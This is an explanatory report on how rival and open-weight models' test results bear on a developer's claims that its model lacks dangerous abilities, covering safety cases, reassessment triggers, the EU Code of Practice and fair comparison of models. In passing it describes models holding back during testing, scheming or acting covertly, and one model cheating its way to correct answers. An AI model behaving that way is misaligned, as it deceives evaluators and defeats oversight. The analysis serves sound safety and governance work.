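# What rival and open-weight models' performance shows about a deployed AI model's capabilities

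## What an inability claim is and how other models bear on it

Before releasing their most capable models, AI developers test them for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack or helping a novice make a biological weapon. If a model does badly on the tests, its developer can argue that release is acceptable because the model could not do the harm even if someone asked it to and no safeguards were in place. That argument rests on an inability claim, which is a claim that a model is safe enough in some respect because it lacks a given dangerous capability.

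Several companies train models of similar size with broadly similar methods, and some publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. So a developer may report that its model lacks an ability and find, a few weeks later, that a rival's model of about the same scale has it. The rival's result is evidence about what the developer's own model can do, and it also changes what people who intend harm can get elsewhere. These two questions are easy to confuse, and a developer that confuses them can get either one badly wrong.

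### Safety cases

Inability claims are usually part of a larger argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the safety case, a format that AI governance has borrowed from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer has the burden of proof, so a reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. A safety case also states its objective (how much risk is too much) and its scope (the conditions under which the argument holds).

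The scope of an inability claim affects how other models bear on it. In the sample case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, risk becomes unacceptable at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The sample developer argues that its model is not capable enough to cause such an event, and leaves a buffer for later improvement. The buffer covers a year of expected gains from better prompts and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps), plus the gains from a stated amount of further training. Once progress has used up the buffer, the developer must write a new case. What outsiders get similar models to do is one sign of whether that has happened.

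Clymer and colleagues (2024) distinguished four ways to argue that a model will not cause harm. A developer can argue that the model cannot do the harmful thing even with no safeguards (inability), that it cannot do so given the safeguards in place (control), or that it could but reliably will not (trustworthiness). The developer can also rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned credibility (deference). *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) takes up these four categories and bases its template on inability because it is the simplest and best understood, and because developers in 2024 were mostly relying on it already, often without spelling it out.

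The argument usually relies on a capability threshold, which company policies define as the level of a dangerous capability at which the developer needs stronger safeguards. Buhl and colleagues point out that showing a model falls below the threshold is not enough for a safety case, because the developer must also explain why a model below it is safe enough to deploy.

### From a harm to a test score

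The template by Goemans and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. It starts from the conclusion the developer wants, that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and breaks it into claims specific enough to test.

The first piece is a harm scenario, made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a technical person with no security expertise, and the target is critical national infrastructure. The worry is that the model would let this person find or exploit vulnerabilities as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", a higher tier of attacker. Developers are meant to pick the easiest scenarios, because a model that cannot help with the least sophisticated attack that would still do serious damage is unlikely to help with harder ones.

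The developer can't test a model by having it attack a real power grid, so it chooses proxy tasks that are feasible to run and should predict success in a real attack. The template uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find and use a weakness in a practice system to reach a hidden string of characters. One set covers finding vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them. Each set needs threshold scores that match the tiers of attacker. According to the template, the best way to set these thresholds is an experiment in which people of each tier try the tasks themselves, for instance with only internet search to help them.

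The next step is the evaluation, in which the model can attempt the tasks alone or with some human oversight, or human participants can attempt them with the model's help. If the scores stay below the apprentice's level, the argument is that the model fails the tasks and so lacks the capability, and that the scenario is therefore no cause for concern.

An inability claim depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in testing. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that the testers used a poor prompt, that they gave the model no tools, or that the model held back. In those last three cases the ability is latent, meaning the model has it but the tests have not brought it out. For the most demanding scenarios, Goemans and colleagues ask evaluators to try many prompts, add tools and scaffolding, and train the model further on relevant examples.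 They should continue until they see no more spurious failures and extra effort yields little. Scenarios with less sophisticated attackers require less elicitation, because those attackers could not do as much themselves.

Even thorough elicitation can't prove that a model is unable to do something, because an inability claim covers every possible attempt. After a hundred failures, the next attempt might still succeed with a better scaffold, and that one success would disprove the claim. Developers therefore rely on assumptions to get from failed attempts to a claim of inability, and a result from another model can cast doubt on several of those assumptions.

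### What a rival's result can upset

Other models' results most directly challenge the assumption that elicitation was good enough. Suppose a model of similar scale, training and general ability solves the tasks that the developer's model failed. The two models may differ in what they can do, or the rival's testers may have known a better way to run theirs. The template advises evaluators to watch public leaderboards and developer forums for enhancements that people are applying to similar models already in use. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is always incomplete, since some people have reasons to keep their improvements private. They recommend setting thresholds conservatively, so that a jump in real-world performance does not immediately amount to a dangerous ability.

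A rival's model can also show that the tests were the wrong ones. If it fails the same capture-the-flag exercises, but criminals with little skill use it to break into a water utility, then either the exercises were a poor stand-in for real attacks or the threshold was too high. The developer's own low score then loses most of its value, even if the testers recorded it correctly and elicitation was faultless. This problem is harder to fix than a missed prompt, because running the same tests again with more effort will not help.

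Goemans and colleagues accept that developers cannot test in advance for wholly new kinds of cyberattack. For these, the template relies on monitoring after release, a written procedure for revising the safety case when the threat landscape changes, and another for taking the model offline in an emergency. A new kind of attack carried out with a rival's model should prompt a revision. The emergency procedure is of little use to the developer of an open-weight model, because copies will already be on other people's machines. That developer therefore needs to anticipate more in the initial safety case.

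Another weakness of the thresholds is that the suggested comparison is with a person who has only internet search. Once a capable open-weight model is free to download, that person is no longer a realistic attacker. The developer's test scores may then be accurate but measure the model's help against an outdated baseline.

### Inability claims in 2026

Although models have improved enormously since 2024, arguments that they are safe still depend heavily on some claims about what they cannot do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the catastrophic risks posed by the company's Claude models, includes a chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The first claim in that chapter's argument is about capability: "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning abilities to act without being noticed. The first limitation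 the chapter lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the chapter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it redacted nothing. Evidence that the models may be more capable than they look would weaken the reviewers' main reason for accepting the low-risk verdict.

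The evidence for inability claims is getting harder to check. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not put an upper bound on its abilities with the tasks available. METR still judged the model likely unable to automate, fully and reliably, frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on weaknesses it had seen during testing, such as misreading nuanced instructions and choosing poor measures of success, and on the trend across earlier models, which Mythos 5 seemed to follow. When tests cannot bound a model's abilities, evaluators already rely partly on what they know of other models, so a surprising result from a comparable rival would matter more than it did when tests alone could settle the question.

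A claim that a model is below a capability threshold can also come into doubt while the overall risk verdict stands. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research and development. A rival's result may likewise weaken a threshold claim without changing the risk verdict.

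### Two questions about one result

An invented case shows how the two readings of a rival's result come apart. Developer A says its model cannot find and exploit unknown weaknesses in industrial control software. The model solved 4 of 50 test tasks, and A had set its threshold at 20. Two months later developer B releases a model of similar scale and general ability, and it solves 31 of the same 50. (All of these figures are made up.)

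B's result should make A less confident in its claim than it was the week before, though it does not prove the claim false, since B's model is a different model. Until then, A could also point out that no model of this scale had shown the ability, which was consistent with its own low score. B may have trained its model on far more security material, in which case the difference is real, or A's testers may have missed something. A cannot tell which from its score of 4 out of 50, so the sensible response is to test more, beginning with its own model in the set-up that B used.

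The same result is also a change in the world, and it may make A's claim matter less. If B has published its model's weights, an attacker who would have failed with A's model can download B's instead. Even if A's claim is true, the inability it describes may protect fewer people than before, because releasing A's model would now add less to the existing danger (its marginal risk).

These two readings can favor opposite decisions for A. The first is a reason to hold back the release, or strengthen its safeguards, until A has done further tests. The second is a reason to think that holding back achieves less than it used to. They do not cancel out, because they answer different questions, and changing a detail of the case can change one answer without changing the other. If B had kept its model on its own servers behind strong safeguards, A would have the same grounds for doubting its tests,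 but attackers would have gained very little. If B's model were open-weight but ten times the size of A's, attackers would have gained a great deal, but A would have learned much less about its own model.

The fact that developer B's model can do X does not support developer A's claim that its own model cannot, though A may be tempted to use it that way. If A's model can do X after all, A has told its users and regulators something false and chosen its safeguards on that basis. A's model may also be cheaper or easier to use than B's, or reach many more people, so the harm it adds may not be small.

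For some risks, the second reading hardly applies. Much of the misalignment chapter in Anthropic's report concerns harm that the company's models might do while working inside it. If a rival's model of similar scale proved good at acting unnoticed, Anthropic would have a reason to doubt the first claim in its argument. But a covert model inside Anthropic would be no less dangerous, because no outside attacker is choosing between the two models.

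## Deciding in advance which other models count

Once developer B's score of 31 out of 50 is public, developer A can always find a reason why it has no bearing on A's own model. B may have used more code in training, more computation, or a different method in the final stages. Any two models differ in some such way, and the people looking for a difference have a product to defend. A can guard against this by writing down, before any rival result arrives, the condition under which A will reopen its claim. The condition has to specify which models and results count, who checks, how soon they act and what they do. It also keeps A from reopening its claim after every impressive demonstration, which would soon lead A to stop taking the exercise seriously.

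### Indicators attached to an argument

Makers of self-driving vehicles already have a method for this. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires them to attach "safety performance indicators" to the claims in their safety cases. Each indicator combines a quantity that the maker measures throughout the product's life, a threshold for that quantity, and the claim that fails if the quantity crosses the threshold. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues applied the idea to frontier AI in what they called dynamic safety cases, which tie an argument's assumptions to indicators that the developer keeps monitoring. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) divides such a safety case into a static portion, which includes the argument, and a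 dynamic portion of indicators and measurements. Links between the two let a reader trace each number to the claim or assumption it bears on.

Engineers define the indicators, collect and analyze violations, and respond. For a vehicle fleet, they can rewrite the safety case, change the software, or restrict operation by lowering speeds, closing off areas or grounding every vehicle. An AI developer can likewise rewrite its safety case, retrain the model or add safeguards, narrow access, or withdraw the model.

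UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which record past harm or near misses, from leading indicators, which give warning beforehand. A crash is a lagging indicator, while a fail-safe that keeps activating unexpectedly is a leading one. The standard does not let makers rely on lagging indicators alone. For an inability claim, a criminal attack carried out with a comparable model would be a lagging indicator, and a comparable model's high score on a test of the same skill would be a leading one.

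Under the rule, a crossed threshold violates the claim, but B's success does not disprove the claim that A's model lacks the skill. A therefore has to attach the indicator to a supporting claim that B's success would falsify, such as "no model of this general level has solved more than a few of these tasks". Many inability arguments rely on a claim like this without stating it. Once A states it, anyone can see when it fails and which conclusions lose support.

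Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked such links. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, criticizes this limit as informal because DeepMind had tied it to nothing measurable. The paper calls for explicit triggers for re-evaluation, such as a jump in capability or new threat intelligence, and stated boundaries beyond which the case no longer holds. Without these, it says, even a well-built case "degrades silently". It also observes that the developer was working to build some of the abilities whose absence the argument relied on, because planning, situational awareness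 and a grasp of what others believe make a product more useful. Rival developers want these abilities for the same reason, so A should expect some comparable model to acquire them.

A claim may be false even if none of its indicators has been violated. Ratiu and colleagues list several ways a set of indicators can fail: it may cover too little of the argument, it may give warning too late, or the response may not work. They suggest a second layer of indicators to monitor the first. One of these detects losses that occur when no indicator lower in the argument has been violated. If someone attacked a water plant using a model that A had not thought to list, A would need to fix its list as well as its claim.

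Upkeep has been a weak point of AI safety cases in general. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes the literature on safety cases for AI alignment for leaving out the rest of a system's life, and recalls safety engineers' old complaint about "shelf-ware", documents that nobody opens again. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives practical reasons, including a flood of operational data, the difficulty of updating arguments automatically and a lack of common standards. An indicator for rival models avoids most of these problems because few models are strong enough to matter, each has a release date, and a small team can obtain the test scores it uses.

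### What makes another model comparable

The list of models is the hardest part of the condition to write. Models can be compared by training compute, parameter count, training data, post-training, general benchmark performance and whether they descend from a common teacher model.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For most language models it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Among models built with similar methods, compute predicts the broad level of ability fairly well, but it predicts any single dangerous skill much less well. Because methods improve, a newer model can match an older one with far less compute. Developers call compute adjusted for this improvement "effective compute". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework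 (Draft)* (2025), a model policy for developers to adapt, includes lighter tests of the developer's own model at each doubling of effective compute. Outsiders can estimate the compute behind an open-weight model if its developer states how much data it used, but their estimates for closed models may easily be wrong by more than a factor of two, a difference large enough to call for new tests under METR's draft.

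Parameter count is exact and public for open-weight models and usually secret for closed ones. It predicts how much memory a model needs and, together with the model's design, what it costs to run, but it predicts ability poorly. A model's "size" can also be ambiguous, because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token and so have both a total count and a much smaller active count. Suppose one model has 400 billion active parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, and another has 100 billion and trains on 60 trillion. Training either one takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so they are of the same scale by compute, but the first has four times as many active parameters.

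Training data affects particular skills more directly. A model trained on a lot of exploit code or virology will probably do better at those subjects than an equally large model that was not. But training data is also what outsiders know least about. Even developers who publish their weights seldom publish the full data, and a rival can do little more than guess at it from the model's answers.

Post-training covers everything done to a model after its initial training on text, including practice at reasoning, coding and using tools. It has a large effect on whether a model can finish a long task, which is what most cyberattacks require. Two models with identical initial training can therefore differ greatly on A's 50 tasks. Outsiders can observe the resulting behavior but rarely learn how the model was post-trained. Differences in post-training are also the easiest to remove. If A has published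 its own weights, anyone with enough skill and money can add the missing practice, so A should not be very reassured by having left it out.

A model's general benchmark level is how well it scores on broad tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Scores on different tests tend to rise together, so this level is the best single predictor of how a model will do on a test it has not yet taken. It also reflects the combined effect of compute, data and method, even if outsiders don't know what those were, and anyone with access to the model can measure it. However, developers can train towards well-known benchmarks, and old benchmarks stop separating strong models from one another. An average can also hide a specialised strength, so a model with heavy security training may look ordinary on general tests and still be exceptional at finding vulnerabilities.

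Descent matters because of distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Students of the same teacher are likely to share some of its abilities and gaps, even if they differ in size. The link is stronger still if A's own model was the teacher. A student that can exploit industrial control software may have learned to do so from A's model, or it may have learned elsewhere. A student that can't do it shows little about the teacher, because distillation loses some abilities. Developers seldom announce that they have distilled a rival's model. A model may sometimes identify itself as another company's product, but this is weak evidence, because it could have learned to do so from the many chatbot transcripts on the web. A's logs of its own service are better evidence if they show someone collecting answers in bulk. A should also treat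 successes by three students of one teacher as weaker evidence than successes by three unrelated models.

A condition that refers only to models "of similar scale" is therefore weak. The phrase can mean compute or parameters, and A doesn't know either precisely for closed rivals. It also leaves out data and post-training, which influence particular dangerous skills the most. Worse, A can broaden or narrow its meaning after the fact. General benchmark level is a better main criterion, because A can measure it on the day a rival appears. A can then use known descent to include models that the benchmarks would leave out.

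Differences in data and post-training should not be a reason to leave a model off the list. They may well explain why B's model did better, but A usually can't check this when the result arrives, and it is the first excuse A would make. A should let the result trigger the condition and look into the explanation during the review.

### A condition written in full

Here is how A might have written its condition before B's release. Every name and number in it is invented.

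| Element | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | No model at or near the general level of A's model solves 12 or more of A's 50 industrial-control tasks. A relies on this as a sign that its own testers have not missed a large ability. |
| Models | Any other developer's model whose average on four named benchmarks is at most 3 points above that of A's model. Also any model known to share a base model or a teacher with A's, whatever its average. There is no lower limit. |
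| Result | 12 or more tasks solved, with any prompts and tools, on A's tasks or on a public set that A has matched to them beforehand. |
| Who checks | An evaluation team that does not report to the head of research or of product, and an outside evaluator that holds its own copy of the tasks. Either can declare the condition met. |
| How soon | A score within 10 working days of a model's release, confirmation of any score of 12 or more within 5 further days, and a retest of A's own model within 20 days after that. |
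| What follows | From confirmation to the end of the retest, A releases nothing new that relies on the claim and gives no new groups access. A retests its model in the rival's set-up. It then either reaffirms the claim and publishes its reasons, or withdraws the claim and adds the safeguards it has promised for models above the threshold. |
| Missed checks | If nobody has produced a score by the deadline, A treats the condition as met. |

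The list has an upper limit but no lower one because a weaker model that solves the tasks is at least as worrying as an equal one, since it gives A more reason to wonder why its own model cannot. A set the trigger at 12 tasks, below its capability threshold of 20, to get a warning before a comparable model reaches the dangerous level. Twelve is the midpoint between the threshold and the score of A's own model, which was 4. Another developer could defend 8 or 16, but the exact number matters less than having fixed it before anyone knew B's score.

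The rule about missed checks is needed because, under the other rules, an indicator that nobody measures looks the same as one that has stayed below its threshold. Without this rule, A could keep its claim by falling behind on testing.

When B releases its model, the model's benchmark average puts it on the list. Its result of 31 tasks is well over the trigger, so A must finish retesting within 35 working days (seven weeks) of B's release. During that time A has admitted nothing about its own model. An open-weight developer cannot recall its model, so before release it should run the same check on every comparable model already available, and set the trigger lower.

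### The EU's definition of a similar model

The most detailed official text on these matters is the European Union's Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. Developers can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers "systemic" risks from the most advanced models, such as large-scale cyberattacks, help with biological and similar weapons, and loss of control over a model.

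Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines a "similar model" as one that the developer assumes to have "materially similar capabilities, propensities, and affordances". Propensities are a model's behavioral tendencies, and affordances are what its situation allows it to do, such as using tools. The developer can base the assumption on any public or private information it has, and doesn't need to be certain. The definition sets no figure for compute or parameters, which is sensible because those predict so little.

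However, it is a poor basis for a trigger because it defines similarity by capability. Before B's test result, A would have assumed that the two models had similar capabilities. Afterwards, A could argue that B's model was never similar, since one model solved 31 tasks and the other 4. A rival's model would then be excluded just when its result became informative. A can avoid this by judging similarity on general benchmarks and descent, leaving out the dangerous skill, and by settling the list of similar models before the test results are known.

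When signatories to the Code identify risks, they must take into account relevant information about similar models. Under Measure 3.1, they gather "model-independent information" about each risk, and the suggested methods include market analyses focused on other models' capabilities. They must use what they find in designing their own tests. A signatory that follows this process closely will learn of B's result. But market analysis is only one of the suggested methods, and Measure 3.1 does not settle what the signatory should do about the result.

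The duty to act comes from two later measures. Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report that justifies why the risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, the report must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Measure 7.6 requires the signatory to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Such an update also calls for redoing the full risk assessment, except for any parts that are still appropriate.

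Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

- one of the conditions listed under Measure 7.2 has come about;
- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more computation at the time of use;
- the model's use, or its integration into other systems, has changed materially;
- a serious incident or near miss has occurred that involved the model or a similar model;
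- new developments undermine the tests' validity outside the laboratory, materially improve testing methods, or suggest for other reasons that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

Only the item about incidents mentions similar models. If someone had used B's model to disable a power station, or nearly done so, A would have an explicit reason to update its report. B's score of 31 is not an incident, so it would count only under the last item, and only if A accepted that the score suggested its own assessment was inaccurate. In UL 4600's terms, the Code lists the lagging indicator for similar models and leaves the leading one to the developer's judgement.

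Measure 7.2 offers a way to close this gap. Open-weight models keep catching up with closed ones, so A can reasonably foresee that a comparable model will show an ability that A has claimed its own model lacks. If A lists such a result among the conditions in its Model Report and specifies which models and what score would count, B's result falls under the first of the five examples and A no longer needs to argue about whether it counts. The Code does not name rival results as something to include, but a signatory that relies on its model's inability and leaves them out would have trouble explaining why it could not have foreseen one.

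METR's example framework, which draws heavily on the Code, leaves similar room for a condition about rival models. Its trigger points for lighter tests are all events in the developer's own work, such as finishing a round of post-training or giving the model new tools. But it also calls for a full reassessment when the assumptions behind the decision to accept a risk change materially, and a developer could include the condition there.

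### Reassurance needs more than a warning

Appendix 2 of the Code covers the opposite use of another model, where a developer argues that its model is safe because it resembles one already judged safe. If a model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk, the developer does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk identified, the developer also does not have to update the Model Report every six months.

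The argument begins with a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions. First, it was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a Model Report at the AI Office. Second, the developer has "sufficient visibility" into its architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safety measures. Third, there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The developer then compares its new model with the reference. It must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must not score higher than the reference on any relevant light benchmark, apart from negligible differences and small gains that add no material risk. The developer must also not know of any difference between the two that could foreseeably raise the risk materially. Where information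 is missing or measurements are uncertain, the developer must leave a wide enough safety margin.

The visibility test excludes most rivals' models. Developers automatically meet it for their own models, and for any other model if they have everything needed to assess it fully, including the parameters. A rival's closed model will almost never meet that standard. Open-weight models come with their parameters but usually not their training data. Models that were on the market before July 2025 don't need the assessment, but a current frontier model would score above them and so fail the comparison. In practice, the reference will nearly always be one of the developer's own earlier models.

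By contrast, A needs only an assumption based on available information to count a model as similar. The difference in standards is justified because the two inferences can fail in different ways. To conclude that its model is as safe as a reference model, A has to rule out every difference that might matter, because a single unknown one could make the conclusion false. To take B's success as a warning, A needs only to think that the two models are alike enough for the success to be informative. An unknown difference weakens the warning without making it worthless. The consequences of error also differ, since a false warning leads to some weeks of testing, while false reassurance may put a dangerous model into use without safeguards.

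Not every report about another model should reopen a claim. A rival's announced score may come from a model that was trained on the answers, or from a test that only looks like A's. A competitor might even exaggerate its results and so cause A trouble. The draft condition therefore allows five days to confirm a score and limits what follows to a retest and a short pause. Evidence of this kind can justify a month of testing, but it is too weak to justify calling a model safe or withdrawing a product.

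A warning can also undo earlier reassurance. Suppose A's small model counts as similarly safe because it scores below A's previous flagship. If B's result gives A reasonable grounds to think the flagship's risks are unacceptable, the flagship no longer qualifies as a safe reference, and scoring below it no longer supports counting the small model as safe. A should keep a list of which models depend on which references, or it may retest the flagship and forget the models that were compared with it.

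(The Code also excuses a model from its security requirements when the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. That exemption concerns what thieves would gain, and is no evidence about what the model can do.)

### Six-month periods and a shorter lag

When a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out everything it had skipped. The Code also requires signatories to send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market.

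In recent measurements, open-weight models have matched the best closed models after about four to seven months, so an open-weight equivalent may appear before the first routine update is due. Suppose that A files its report on January 1 and a comparable open-weight model shows the missing skill on May 1. The next routine report is due around July 1. If the May result also disqualifies the flagship as a reference, A has until November 1, ten months after the original report, to find a new basis for its small model. By then, open-weight developers could have caught up with another generation of closed models.

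The routine update may not come at all, because a signatory need not send one if its model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report. B's result changes what A has reason to believe about these properties, but not the properties themselves. An unaltered model can thus go without a scheduled review while the evidence about it shifts. The remaining deadline is the one in Measure 7.6, under which an update is due within a "reasonable amount of time", with no number of days given. A's condition sets the limit at seven weeks from release to retest. Most of that is the 20 working days for the retest, which is also the minimum that Samwald and colleagues consider appropriate for most evaluations. DeepMind's four-month limit was informal, but it fell at the short end of the lag.

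The Commission appears to have published nothing in 2026 that changes these rules. In September, its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still presented the July 2025 text and mentioned no amendment. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by mid-2027, and it may issue guidance in the meantime. Signatories would be invited to sign any new version. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reported that the AI Office met with signatories in July 2026 and explained how analyzing the use of released models can support risk assessment. Such analysis helps a developer notice misuse of its own model, but not results from other developers' models.

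The newest guidance concerns who should do the checking. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, October 2026) interprets the part of the Code that divides the work into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The Code suggests that the executive in charge of monitoring should not also run research or product development. A's condition follows this by keeping the evaluation team separate from both.

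*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections since August 2, 2026, and that it sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Martino Lena, in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026), argues that access alone will not be enough, because developers still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Developers make the same kind of choice when they decide which rivals are comparable, and publishing the list would let outsiders object to an omission before it mattered.

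The AI Office can also make comparisons that A cannot. Each signatory's Model Report includes a high-level description of the model's architecture, training method and data, so if A and B have both signed, the Office has information about each company's model that the other company lacks. It has less information about open-weight models. The Commission's September list of signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, but not Meta, Alibaba or Moonshot, all of which have released open-weight models.

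## Testing the other model on equal terms

Developer A's condition gives its testers five working days to confirm a rival's high score, and rerunning the tasks is only part of that work. A score depends on both the model and its set-up: the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, the safeguards left on, and the limit on tokens read and written. If B's testers used a better set-up than A's, the gap between 31 and 4 out of 50 reflects differences in the set-ups as well as the models.

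Testers can put two models on equal terms by giving both the same set-up, or by finding the best set-up for each. The same set-up is easier for outsiders to check, but it may favor one model, often the one the testers developed it on. Tuning the set-up for each model gives a better measure of what each can do, but a difference in scores may then come from how hard the testers worked on each. To find out whether its own tests missed an ability, A should run both models in the same set-up and then see how far each improves with tuning. To judge what attackers have gained, A needs only the best result from B's model, because attackers have no reason to limit that model to tools that also suit A's.

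### What goes into a score

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures how much scaffolding can improve a model's results. The difference was largest in late 2024, on a public set of software-repair tasks called SWE-bench, where the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the strongest model with a minimal scaffold. The difference has since shrunk, though the institute can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the test has become too easy to show their effect.

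Even the wording of a prompt can affect a model's score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored above 95% on all three mathematics tests, about level with the best closed models.

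CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers at reduced numerical precision, because Z.ai seems to serve the model that way. To check that neither the lower precision nor a configuration error had weakened the model, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two public tests. A should likewise try to reproduce B's published scores on harmless tests, because if it can't, a low score on the industrial-control tasks may only mean that A is running B's model badly.

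Token budgets are hard to compare because testers count tokens differently. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, so it soon takes in far more tokens than it writes. For several tests, CAISI counts output tokens in full, unique input tokens at 23%, and total input tokens at 2%. A hypothetical run with 200,000 output tokens, 1 million unique input tokens and 10 million total input tokens would use 200,000 + 230,000 + 200,000 = 630,000 weighted tokens, well within CAISI's limit of 1 million for capture-the-flag tasks. A tester who set the same limit but counted every token equally would have stopped the run about a tenth of the way through.

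Testers also score repeated attempts differently. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task each time, its average success rate over five attempts will be about 10%, but its chance of solving the task at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The average is better for comparing models, but the chance of at least one success is closer to what matters for a serious attack, provided that failed attempts don't set the attacker back much. A few failures are also weak evidence of inability. A model with a 10% chance per run will fail ten runs in a row 35% of the time, and ten straight failures are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as high as 26%.

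Refusals distort comparisons by making the better-guarded model look less able. The nonprofit SaferAI encountered this problem in 2026 when it compared GLM-5.2 with closed models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cyber or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. If SaferAI had counted those refusals as failures, GLM-5.2 would have outscored a model that SaferAI considers a few months more advanced. The Next Web gives no scores, and it leaves unclear how SaferAI ranked GLM-5.2 in cyber against a model it could not finish testing. Its account is therefore better evidence about refusals than about the size of the capability gap.

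The remedy is to test versions of the models without their safeguards. For its capability tests, CAISI used closed US models with the filters around them switched off but their trained refusals still in place. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had fuller access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares several versions built on the same underlying model, including one with neither filters nor trained refusals for biology. An early version with only the filters off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every one. Because a developer can change a model's refusal rate so easily, the rate is a poor guide to what the model knows.

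Test results also depend on how the tasks are framed. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build an exploit (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability). A tester who only asked questions would have concluded that the model had strong safeguards.

A model may also have seen the test questions, or others very like them, in training. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public SWE-bench Verified (75.3% to 81.0%) and by about 36 points on PortBench (41.7% to 78.0%). Contamination may not explain all of this difference, because Opus 4.8 also scored lower on PortBench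 (60.7%) than on SWE-bench Verified (87.1%), and the two tests require somewhat different skills. A's 50 tasks are useful here only if A has kept them private.

A model can get correct answers by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Z.ai's next model did so in tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' offensive security skills. If B's model found the hidden strings in A's tasks through a flaw in the test environment, its 31 successes would not be evidence that it can attack industrial software. A's testers therefore need to read the records of successful runs as well as count the successes.

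### AISI's comparison of July 2026

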